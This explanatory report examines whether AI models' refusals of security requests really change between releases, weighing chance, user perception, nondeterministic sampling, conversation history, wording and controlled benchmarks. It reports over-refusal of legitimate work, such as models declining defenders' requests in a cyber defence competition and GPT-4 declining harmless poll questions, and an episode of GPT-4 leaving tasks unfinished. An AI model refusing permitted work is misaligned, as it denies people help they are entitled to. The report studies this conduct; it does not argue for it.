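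Two people using the same release can therefore face different limits if only one of them has approval. Two approved colleagues can also face different limits, since the Daybreak switch in the Codex app is off by default. Limits may also differ between users who never applied for approval. Anthropic says it is refining its safeguards partly by considering account trust signals, and OpenAI can temporarily revoke an organisation's access to certain models when its traffic looks suspicious enough.

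Vetted users can also lose their looser limits when they upgrade. According to OpenAI, Blue approval reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Sol or GPT-6.2 Astra, which require Red approval for this. Individuals cannot apply for Red. An independent researcher with Blue approval who moves from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra therefore returns to standard limits. For this group, the complaint that new releases are stricter is correct under OpenAI's published policy.

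### The burden on defenders

Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, argued in August 2026 that these limits hinder defenders more than attackers. It calls the time defenders lose to refusals a "safety penalty", which attackers avoid by running open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Attackers can also remove a model's safety training, though Talos thinks they rarely need to. In its view, the best commercial models were far enough ahead a few months earlier to make the refusals worth tolerating. Since then, it says, open models have closed most of the gap while the limits on commercial models have tightened.

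Talos and Anthropic both implicitly judge limits by whether a restricted model offers attackers something they cannot get elsewhere. They disagree about how large that advantage is, and Talos gives no measurements of it. If it is very small, strict limits protect very little, but defenders can also switch to an open model with little loss of quality. A large advantage would mean that the limits keep something valuable from attackers and that defenders lose more when a commercial model refuses them.

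Switching is still a burden. Talos points out that most security teams lack the hardware and skills to run a large model themselves, and that hosted alternatives often offer too little unfiltered capacity. Trusted access helps only those who have it before an attack begins. Even Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access is too slow for a team that applies during an attack. Red Team reviews have a two-week target, which Anthropic is currently missing because of high demand.

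### Deciding by what an answer contributes

Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at Irregular, propose to narrow the limits by judging what an answer would contribute to an attack or a defence, whatever its topic. Their framework rates a request on five points:

- offensive action contribution: how much of an attack the answer would carry out;
- offensive risk: how much harm that attack could do;
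- technical complexity: how much expertise the answer would supply;
- defensive benefit: how far it could improve someone's security;
- expected frequency: how often legitimate users ask for such a thing.

The first three ratings give an estimate of the danger. An answer is more dangerous if it makes a harmful attack more likely to succeed. Help with a simple step adds little danger because the attacker could probably manage that step alone. The benefit depends on how many people would use the answer and how much it would help each of them, so refusing a common request loses more benefit than refusing a rare one.

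The paper compares two requests for ways to make software start automatically, one on Windows and the other on a Cisco Meraki network device. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, puts both under the same heading. The paper's framework rates the Windows request as low-risk, fairly simple and quite common among legitimate users, and the Meraki request as medium-risk, expert-level and uncommon. The framework leaves the choice of policy to the developer, who could allow the Windows request and refuse the Meraki one. The strictest policy in the paper would refuse both, because it requires at least a moderate defensive benefit, and the experts rated the benefit of both as negligible.

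The framework also depends on human experts for its ratings, and they sometimes disagree. The paper does not solve the problem of rating requests automatically, which a service with millions of users would need to do. The framework judges each request separately, so it can miss an attack split into harmless-looking pieces, like GTG-1002. The paper also suggests combining the framework with identity checks, so that verified users could have looser limits.

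Its ratings assume a full and correct answer, so they do not depend on which model receives the request. If a developer applied such a policy accurately and a new release refused something the old one had allowed, the developer must have changed its tolerance for risk. Under Anthropic's uplift test, however, a request can move from blocked to allowed because other models have learned to do the task, even if the rule stays the same.

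## The case that users often mistake chance for change

Some of the changes that users reported in 2026 match developers' announcements, such as the new classifier on Fable 5 in July, but many others don't. Sceptics attribute most of these unmatched reports to chance and to the way people notice, remember and report refusals. Even careful users can mistake chance for change. If a model refuses a small share of borderline requests more or less at random, some users will get more refusals one week than the week before, without any update in between.

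Suppose a model refuses 5% of a certain kind of security request, and each refusal is independent of the others. Someone who sends 20 such requests a week has a 36% chance of getting no refusals in a given week and about a 7.5% chance of getting three or more. The chance of getting none one week and three or more the next is therefore 2.7%. If 100,000 people use the model this way, about 2,700 of them will see this increase over a given two weeks, even though the model hasn't changed. About 2,700 others will see the opposite, but few of them will write about it.

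Real refusals also cluster, since one flagged file can block a whole session, and this makes such streaks more common.

### What users notice and remember

People remember refusals more than answers because refusals interrupt their work. The fiction writer at Android Authority who got a refusal in one chat and help in the next recalled that at first "every other conversation" seemed to bring pushback. The writer then spent a weekend trying to provoke three Claude models and met real pushback in one of about half a dozen chats. Anthropic may have loosened the models' restrictions in between, but half a dozen chats are too few to show it, and the earlier figure was an impression rather than a count. The article also polled readers on whether Claude was "pushing back harder", but the 631 people who voted had opened an article about Claude getting worse, so they were unlikely to be a fair sample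 of its users.

Users also tend to compare different tasks. When someone says a model "used to do this", they often remember it doing something similar, perhaps on a smaller project or at the start of a session. People also try harder things as they learn what a model can do. A security worker who began with code reviews may be asking for proofs of concept six months later, and will then get more refusals even if the model has not changed.

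Rising expectations may add to the complaints. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that a declining product and rising standards would lead to the same complaints. It also cites research that attributes falling online ratings of unchanged products to changes in who rates them. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes a similar effect it calls habituation, in which people get used to what once felt magical and notice the flaws more.

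Habituation explains complaints about quality better than complaints about refusals. Higher standards can make the same answer seem worse, but they don't make a full answer look like a refusal, though a partial answer that once seemed fine may start to look like one. Sceptics therefore have to explain complaints about refusals mainly by chance, faulty memory and changes in what people ask.

A complaint can have a real cause even when it sounds as if the user has just got used to the model. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a user wrote that no trace was left of the "extraordinarily impressive model" of the first days, though the model was still very good. A reply said that OpenAI had recently released a fix.

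### What a complaint count leaves out

The number of complaints depends on how many requests users send, what share of them the service refuses, and what share of the refusals users report. In the invented figures below, each user sends 100 security requests a month.

| Situation | Users | Requests refused | Refusals reported | Complaints a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
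| Four times as many users | 40,000 | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 40 |
| More visible error message, or press attention | 10,000 | 1% | 4 in 1,000 | 40 |
| Twice the users and twice the reporting | 20,000 | 1% | 2 in 1,000 | 40 |
| Stricter filter | 10,000 | 4% | 1 in 1,000 | 40 |

Complaints rise fourfold in every case, but the service has become stricter only in the last. Users can also miss a real change. If the refusal rate doubles but half of those who would have complained switch to another model instead, the number of complaints stays at 10.

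The missing figure matters for the Claude Code complaints, which rose more than tenfold between mid-2025 and April 2026. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gained many new users in this period, and that its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April. Revenue is only a rough guide to the number of users, and it doesn't show how many of them do security work. Still, growth on this scale could explain a good part of the rise in complaints, though not why several saved sessions stopped working at once in early April.

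The share of refusals that people report probably rose as well. An error message with fixed wording is easy to search for, and the search leads to a thread where others have already complained. Press coverage has a similar effect, as that spring's complaints about Claude's quality show. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, posted a long analysis on GitHub on 2 April. According to VentureBeat, screenshots of it spread on X nine days later, and two technology sites then amplified it. After that, anyone who had a bad session with Claude had a ready explanation for it and a place to report it.

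Anthropic and OpenAI could supply the missing total number of requests, because they can count both the requests they receive and the ones they block. But Anthropic's 5% figure for Fable 5 isn't specific to security requests.

### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

In the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had become worse. On 13 July, Peter Welinder, an OpenAI executive, denied it and offered a hypothesis, quoted in Digital Trends: "When you use it more heavily, you start noticing issues you didn't see before."

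*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. The researchers put the same questions to each snapshot directly, with the default instructions and a low-randomness setting. One set consisted of 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer, and the researchers labelled every response by hand. GPT-4 answered 21% of these questions in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2% to 8%.

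GPT-4 became more reluctant to answer, while GPT-3.5 became, if anything, less reluctant. The GPT-3.5 result depends on a difference of six questions, so chance could account for much of it. The fall in GPT-4's answers is harder to attribute to chance, although OpenAI presumably wanted it, given the kind of questions used. GPT-4's refusals also shrank from a paragraph of explanation in March to just an apology in June, which may have made the same decision feel more abrupt.

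GPT-4 also became much less willing to answer harmless questions. Chen and colleagues gave the models 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of them in March but only 22.1% in June. In June it would reply, for example, that as an AI it had no personal opinions. GPT-3.5 answered almost all of them both times. Users who complained that summer that GPT-4 had started to decline ordinary questions were right, at least about questions like these.

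Readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 had become less intelligent, mostly because of its results on mathematics and code. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study showed a change in behaviour, not capability. A capability is something a model can do, while its behaviour is how it responds to a particular prompt. Models acquire capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and which developers never repeat for the largest models. Developers then shape behaviour through regular fine-tuning, which is much cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore expect behaviour to shift often while capabilities stay much the same.

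In the code test, for example, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June snapshot put formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues stripped out everything that wasn't code, they found that the share of correct programs had risen from 52% to 70%.

The mathematics test had a different flaw. Chen and colleagues at first asked only about prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would get full marks. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers (numbers that are not prime) and found that the March snapshot nearly always guessed "prime" and the June snapshot nearly always guessed "composite". Chen and colleagues later added composites, and the March snapshot still did better, with 84% correct against 51%. But their composites included even numbers, which are easy to recognise, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had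 removed any number with a small factor.

The distinction between capability and behaviour is a weaker answer to complaints about refusals, because a refusal is behaviour. A model that declines to write a proof of concept may be able to write one, but the user is complaining that it won't. Narayanan and Kapoor did not dispute the figures on sensitive questions, and they conceded that a change in behaviour can disrupt a user's workflow as much as a lost capability can.

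The programmer Willison (2023) also agreed with the sceptics. He thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off and people were seeing more of the flaws. But he thought the lack of release notes might matter more, since developers were building software on a model that changed every few months without documentation. Chen and colleagues had two labelled snapshots to compare, but people using a general model name have less warning of a change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a later test in which Kirgis and colleagues tried ChatGPT-5 twice under one such name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

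### The "lazy" GPT-4 of December 2023

In late 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy, ignoring instructions and leaving work unfinished. Semafor reported that after Thanksgiving some users saw it refuse to complete tasks. On 8 December OpenAI (2023) replied from the ChatGPT account on X: "we haven't updated the model since Nov 11th, and this certainly isn't intentional." One user asked whether this meant that expectations were rising.

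OpenAI's statement covers only the four weeks before the post, so it does not rule out that the version in place since 11 November was lazier from the start and that users took a few weeks to notice. OpenAI allowed for this in a follow-up post, which Search Engine Roundtable quotes. It wrote that the model had not changed itself, but that the model might do worse on only some prompts and that customers and staff might take a long time to spot the pattern. The Decoder noted that GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version, had recently solved fewer problems on code benchmarks, but considered it unclear whether performance had fallen.

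Some users proposed that ChatGPT did less work in December, because its hidden instructions include the date and the model might have learned from its training text that people slow down then. Rob Lynch, a developer, tested the idea by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task 477 times with a date in May and 477 times with one in December. The answers averaged 4,298 in length for May and 4,086 for December (Willison, 2023). According to Lynch's statistical test, this 5% difference was very unlikely to be due to chance.

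Ian Arawjo, an AI researcher, then tried to reproduce the effect with 240 answers and could not (Science Times, 2023). A sample that size should usually reveal a difference as large as Lynch's. Even if the effect had been real, answers 5% shorter would hardly explain why people were getting unfinished work.

The failed replication counts against the winter-break hypothesis, the best-known explanation for the complaints, but users may still have been right that GPT-4 had changed. In February 2024 Sam Altman said that GPT-4 "should now be much less lazy" (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT 'should now be much less lazy!'*), which suggests that OpenAI had found something to fix.

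### Declines that users noticed before the company did

In early August 2025, some users began to report that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the normal variation in feedback. By late August the reports had become frequent and persistent enough for the company to investigate, and it found three faults in the systems that run its models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them in unusual detail:

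- A routing error sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests when it began on 5 August, and 16% in the worst hour of 31 August.
- A faulty server setting, introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or obvious errors into code.
- A change deployed the same day exposed a bug in a compiler (software that translates code into instructions for a chip). The bug sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration, so the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next.

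About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and their follow-up messages were then likely to go there too. One user could therefore have trouble for a whole session while a colleague had none. A sceptic who tried the same prompt and got a good answer would have learned very little about whether the first user's trouble was real.

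Anthropic's own tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules made the decline harder to detect by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, found that talk of declining performance rose by 6.8 percentage points after the release of Claude 4.1. It links the rise to a fault that Anthropic had acknowledged and marked as resolved. One user objected that "the degradation is still there for me and plenty of others". Anthropic was still rolling out fixes in mid-September, so the complaint may have been accurate rather than a grudge.

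None of these faults concerned refusals, and Anthropic said it never reduces quality because of demand, so the episode is not evidence that companies secretly tighten their limits. It does show that users can be right about a problem even when the company sincerely finds nothing wrong.

OpenAI's investigation of its coding agent, Codex, that autumn also supported the sceptics. Complaints had grown around the launch of a new model in September 2025, and a team of engineers spent a week investigating them full time. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported some small faults but no single large one that would explain a steady decline. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made answers switch language affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Some users were also getting worse results partly because they were asking more of Codex. The team found that more people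 were using it, that they had connected it to more outside tools, and that more of their sessions ran so long that the software had to summarise the conversation and start again, which made the model less accurate.

In spring 2026, both sides were partly right about Claude Code. Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 session files and concluded that Claude had been thinking less since February. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that she had probably misread part of the data, because Anthropic had begun to hide the model's reasoning without reducing it. BridgeMind, a benchmark company, then announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from second place to tenth in its test and lost 15 points of accuracy. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the earlier run had used six tasks and the later one 30. By his count, the score on the six tasks in both runs had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%.

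BridgeMind's comparison was poor evidence, but Claude Code really had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to the lower default effort in March and to two further changes. One was a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. The other was an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm from it, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) recalls that the company had at first implied that users were largely to blame.

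A user's report that a model has started to refuse is a reason to run a test, even before the company confirms a change. It isn't proof of a change, because chance, growth and attention can produce the same report. Some reports are much more useful than others. Anthropic credited its April fixes to people who had sent feedback from inside the product or posted specific examples that its engineers could reproduce.

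## How much refusals vary when nothing has been updated

A language model can refuse a request and comply with the identical request a minute later, without being updated in between. Part of this variation is chance, because models generate text partly at random. The earlier conversation and the wording of the request also affect whether a model refuses, and users easily overlook differences in either. A reported change is weak evidence of an update unless it is larger than these effects.

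### Why identical requests get different answers

A model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. Suppose that the model's reply to a borderline request has an 80% chance of opening with a token that leads into an answer and a 20% chance of opening with one that leads into a refusal. About one reply in five will then start as a refusal, and it will usually end as one, because each token depends on those before it.

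The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, the software squares them, so 80% and 20% become 0.64 and 0.04, or about 94% and 6% after rescaling. At zero, it takes the most probable token.

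Temperature zero should therefore give the same answer every time, but it often doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the problem to rounding. Computers store the numbers inside a model with limited digits, so the order in which a chip adds them can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 plus 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

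The order changes because a server processes requests from many users in batches. A chip may divide up its sums differently for a large batch than for a small one, and batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see or control. The resulting differences in rounding are tiny, but they can change which token the software picks when two are almost tied, and the rest of the answer then differs too.

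A server running a language model gives consistent results as long as it receives exactly the same set of requests from all users, which practically never happens on a public service. Engineers often attribute the inconsistency to parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines rejects that explanation for language models because a chip that repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times got exactly the same result each time.

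To measure the effect, the company sent Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the engineers changed the software so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new software was slower, though. In a test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 even with an improved version, so a company with many users has a reason to accept some variation.

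Most of these differences change an answer's wording without changing whether the model refuses. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested whether batching alone can turn a refusal into compliance or the reverse. In three small models, automatic scoring suggested that batching changed 0.51% of decisions on safety prompts. A manual review confirmed only 17 of 63 suspected changes, mostly because the scoring software had misread refusals with new wording. This lowered the estimate to about 0.16%. When Kadadekar reran 55 suspected cases, 22 changed again with ordinary software, but none changed with software that kept the order of addition fixed. The effect is therefore real, but rare in these models. Across a wider set of 15 models, the automatically scored rate of change ranged from 0% to 2.39%.

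*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) gives higher figures for repeated runs at temperature zero. Only 12% to 58% of the responses were identical from one run to the next, and the verdict on whether the model had refused changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. Roughly equal numbers of verdicts changed to and from refusal, so the total number of refusals hardly changed. Another AI model judged the responses, so some of the changes may be scoring errors like those that Kadadekar found.

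### How often decisions flip

At higher temperatures, sampling adds much more variation. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured this in four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), which is small by current standards. The study first appeared in December 2025, and Larsen revised it in October 2026. It used 876 harmful prompts from two standard test sets. Each model responded to every prompt 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (numbers that fix the sequence of random draws). Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, then labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance.

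Larsen's stability index for a prompt is the share of responses that received the commonest label:

SSI = (count of the commonest decision) / N

N is the number of responses, in this case 20. If a model refuses 15 times, gives three partial answers and complies twice, the index is 15/20, or 0.75. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8. The flip rate is the share of prompts with at least one response that differs from the others.

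| Model | Flip rate, all 20 settings | Unstable prompts | Flip rate at temperature 0 (five seeds) | Flip rate at temperature 1 (five seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 6.7% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 10.4% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

The average index fell slightly, from 0.977 at temperature zero to 0.942 at temperature 1, because most prompts got the same decision every time. A minority of prompts accounted for nearly all the variation.

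A flip rate of 27% overstates how often a user who tries twice will get two different decisions. A prompt counts as a flip if even one of its 20 responses differs from the rest, so the rate rises with the number of tries. If a model refuses a request 5% of the time, the chance of at least one refusal in 20 tries is 64%, but the chance that two tries disagree is only 9.5%.

Most users who report a change are comparing two tries, or not many more. Suppose an unchanged model refuses a request 20% of the time. The chance that it helps on the first try and refuses on the second is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. The reverse is equally likely, so two tries give different results 32% of the time. For any refusal probability p, the chance of different results is 2p(1 − p), which peaks at 50% when the model refuses half the time. Half of these differences look like a new restriction, and half look like a relaxed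 one.

Models' decisions on hacking requests were less stable than on most others in Larsen's study. The 118 hacking prompts had an average stability index of 0.862, and 22% of them were unstable. The index was much lower for requests for copyrighted text, at 0.568, and reached 0.990 for prompts about self-harm. Larsen suggests that decisions vary most where the boundary of harm is unclear. The categories are rough, because Larsen assigned them by keyword search, but the results within each model fit this explanation, because prompts that a model complied with more often tended to have less stable decisions.

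All of the prompts asked for something harmful, so the study does not show how often models' decisions vary on legitimate security work. Models probably make the same decision nearly every time they are asked to explain a compiler warning. Their decisions on requests for a proof of concept, which are closer to the boundary between answering and refusing, may vary more than their decisions on Larsen's average prompt, since any model would refuse many of the study's prompts.

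The judge also made mistakes. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 prompts, but the judge labelled the identical responses inconsistently for nine of those prompts. These errors account for at least nine of the model's 81 flips at temperature zero. Llama had only one such case among 643 prompts.

Many other flips depend on how one counts partial answers. The average flip rate across the four models was 24.9% when partial answers had their own label. It falls to 17.8% if they count as compliance, and to 11.4% if they count as refusals. A user who notices only whether the model helped at all is counting partial answers as compliance, and so would see fewer flips than the 24.9% figure suggests.

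These small models also ran without a provider's filter, which makes most of the refusal decisions on commercial services. Saebo and colleagues ran each part of their security tasks only once per model, so their data can't show how often a filter would change its decision when the same request is repeated.

*RefusalBench* offers an indirect estimate, although for biology prompts. It sent each prompt to Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 five times at a temperature of 0.7. The two releases made different decisions in only six of 703 matched trials, three in each direction. They could not have matched so closely if chance often reversed either release's decisions, so chance seems to have had very little effect on refusals of these single-message prompts on Anthropic's service. A coding agent's refusals may be less predictable, even with a perfectly consistent filter, because the filter also reads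 the model's output, which differs from run to run.

### What came earlier in the session

A model's decision can also depend on what it has said earlier in the conversation. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3R-Bench, a set of 150 questions from Security StackExchange, a public question-and-answer site. Three experts sorted the questions into benign, ambiguous and high-risk groups of 50 each. The eight models tested included Claude Opus 4.6, three versions of GPT-5.6 and several Chinese models.

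The main comparison used the 50 ambiguous questions, for a total of 400 question-model pairs. Each model received each question in three ways, with no earlier conversation, after a conversation in which the assistant appeared to have refused it, and after one in which the assistant appeared to have accepted it. The researchers fabricated these conversations, so the models had never made the earlier decisions.

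| Outcome (400 pairs) | Asked directly | After an earlier refusal | After an earlier acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 75.3% | 57.8% | 81.0% |
| Partial answer | 19.0% | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Refusal | 2.3% | 8.8% | 1.8% |
| Provider block | 3.5% | 1.5% | 3.0% |

An earlier refusal lowered compliance by 17.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12 to 23). Most of the drop was a shift from full to partial answers, so a user in this position would more often see the model become vague than refuse. An earlier acceptance raised compliance by less than six points. In a smaller repeat with 20 questions and five models, compliance again fell after a refusal, from 93.0% to 74.3%, but did not rise after an acceptance.

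The effect of an earlier refusal varied widely between models. GLM-5's full answers fell from 38 of 50 to 19 after a refusal, while Qwen3-Next's fell only from 48 to 46. On clearly benign questions, an earlier refusal made almost no difference, and the eight models gave 397 full answers out of 400. A chance refusal early in a conversation could therefore plausibly explain why a model won't fully answer a borderline request, but not why it won't fully answer a plainly harmless one.

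Yang and colleagues also tried a longer conversation about the same task, using 75 of the questions. Compliance was 74.2% when they asked directly and 57.2% at the end of the conversation. It fell in six of the eight models, most sharply in Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose full answers dropped from 67 to 20. This time, full answers to benign questions fell too, from 199 to 180 out of 200. The last message in the conversation was worded differently from the direct question, so length alone may not explain the fall. Still, when a full answer had turned into a refusal, 54% of the new responses referred to the earlier conversation, compared with 5% when the model still complied.

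These results suggest how one chance refusal could affect the rest of a session. If a model happens to refuse an ambiguous request, that refusal becomes part of the conversation and makes full help less likely on the next message. Another user could send the same messages, get help at the start and have no trouble afterwards. This may have happened to the fiction writer whom Claude refused in one conversation and helped in the next. But the fabricated histories show only that this effect is possible, because real users usually explain, rephrase or give up after a refusal.

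The smaller repeat also measured how much answers vary by chance. The researchers ran the same question three times with the same model and history, and checked whether the runs differed in giving a full answer. Runs differed 7.3% of the time for direct questions, 12.7% after a refusal and 4.7% after an acceptance. For someone who asks a commercial model a security question twice, 7.3% is a better guide than Larsen's flip rates, because the questions were real, several of the models were recent and the figure compares runs with each other. But it is an average over only 20 questions, and a single borderline question could vary much more.

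GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the eight models in the test, also labelled the responses. That could have biased the comparison between models, but three security experts reviewed 200 of the labels and confirmed them all after discussion.

### How the request is worded

People seldom repeat a request word for word, and small differences in wording may affect whether a model refuses. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 single-message exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender at this authorised event. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024.

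The models declined 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude declined 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The models declined 30.5% of requests that contained one of 11 attack-related words, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest.

This comparison is between different students' requests, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the words. A student who writes "exploit" may also want something closer to an attack. Campbell and colleagues found that the presence of attack-related words and statements of authorisation alone predicted refusals poorly, scoring 0.572 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to have responded to how closely a request resembled harmful ones, and vocabulary was only part of that resemblance. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a shorter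 account for general readers, puts more blame on surface wording than these results support.

Models refused 21.8% of requests that stated the user's authorisation, for example by mentioning the competition, and 11.6% of those that didn't. Among requests with attack-related words, they refused 50.0% with such a statement and 28.7% without. The researchers suggest that models may have learned to associate claims of permission with attempts to trick them. Alternatively, students may have mentioned their authorisation mainly when a task looked suspicious.

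To separate these explanations, the researchers resubmitted refused prompts without the statements, which lowered the refusal rate from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of those prompts would have succeeded on a second try by chance, so the statements' own effect is probably smaller than this drop. How much smaller is unclear, because neither account gives a result for resubmitting the prompts unchanged. The effect may also depend on the model, since Saebo and colleagues found that stating a role made little difference to three of the five newer models they tested.

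Refusals also varied with the kind of task. The models refused 43.8% of requests for system hardening (making a computer's settings more secure), 34.3% of those for malware analysis, and none for log analysis. A user who switches to another kind of task can therefore easily mistake the difference for a change in the model.

The exact refusal rates are uncertain and probably lower than reported. Software identified refusals by searching for typical phrases, and it counted deflections and vague answers as well as outright refusals. Campbell nevertheless calls the whole 12.2% "outright" in a shorter account. In a check of 200 responses, the software labelled 50% as refusals, while human reviewers labelled only 35%.

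Developers usually place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's conversation with a model. *RefusalBench* tested four alternative system prompts on five models, using 36 of its biology prompts. The refusal rates of the two Claude models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, but those of the other three changed by 26.7 to 86.7 points. An edit to a harness's instructions could therefore affect refusals much more than most model updates do, and the user would probably never see the edit.

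### How large a change has to be

One success followed by one refusal is very weak evidence of an update. If the model refuses the request 20% of the time, one in five users who got help yesterday will get a refusal today.

A repeated result is much harder to attribute to chance than a single one. A user might send the same prompt in six new conversations and get help in the first three and refusals in the last three. This pattern is most likely to occur by chance if the model refuses half the time, and even then the probability is only 1 in 64. For five successes followed by five refusals, it is 1 in 1,024. A few users will still see such a run by luck, so it is stronger evidence of a change when several people report the same reversal at the same time.

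Smaller changes take many more attempts to detect. If an unchanged model refuses 20% of the time and a user makes ten attempts before a suspected update and ten after it, the two counts will differ by four or more refusals in about one in 20 comparisons. With 100 attempts each time, a difference of 12 or more is about as rare. A user who makes only a handful of attempts therefore cannot tell whether a rise from 20% to 30% is more than chance.

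The direction of the differences also helps distinguish a real change from chance. Chance should produce roughly as many new refusals as new successes, as it did in the repeated runs at temperature zero. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, *RefusalBench* recorded 112 trials in which only the newer release refused and one in which only the older release did, so chance is not a credible explanation.

A large change in refusals does not by itself show that a model has been updated, because conversation history or wording could also explain it. Compliance fell by about 17 points after an earlier refusal and by the same amount in the longer conversations. In a smaller repeat of the longer conversations, it fell by 39 points. Even a 40-point drop between a new chat and a long session may therefore have nothing to do with an update. A different system prompt can make a still larger difference, so if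 the harness has also changed, a jump from almost no refusals to almost all refusals could come from either the harness or an update.

If the model receives exactly the same text in a new conversation, neither the conversation history nor the wording can explain any difference in its responses. Five successes followed by five refusals, or a rise of at least 12 percentage points in the refusal rate over 100 attempts, then suggests that the service has changed. The change may be in the filter or the limits on the user's account rather than in the model.

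## What controlled comparisons of successive releases found

A researcher can test whether a new release refuses more than an old one by sending both the same requests under the same conditions. Few of the users who complained in 2026 did this, but several research teams did. They found large differences between releases, with some becoming stricter and others more willing to help. The fullest comparison on security work is CyberDualEval, a benchmark that Saebo and colleagues published in November 2026.

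### What has to stay the same

A comparison shows nothing if the prompts are so easy that every release answers them. *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety* quotes Anthropic's figures for refusals of harmless requests on sensitive topics, which were 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.23% for Opus 4.5. The rate nearly doubled, but a user would have to send about a thousand such requests to get one extra refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem with XSTest, an older set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Six recent models wrote refusals to only 0.4% to 2.8% of those prompts, compared with 15.2% to 45.2% on FalseReject, a newer and harder set.

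The choice of prompts can even change which release over-refuses more. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on about 1,000 safe prompts chosen because other models had refused them. Meta's Llama 2 7B refused 87.4% of them, and the later Llama 3.1 8B 31.0%. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared the same two models on ToxiGen, a set of toxic and harmless statements, and found slightly more over-refusal in the newer model (8.6%) than in the older one (6.6%).

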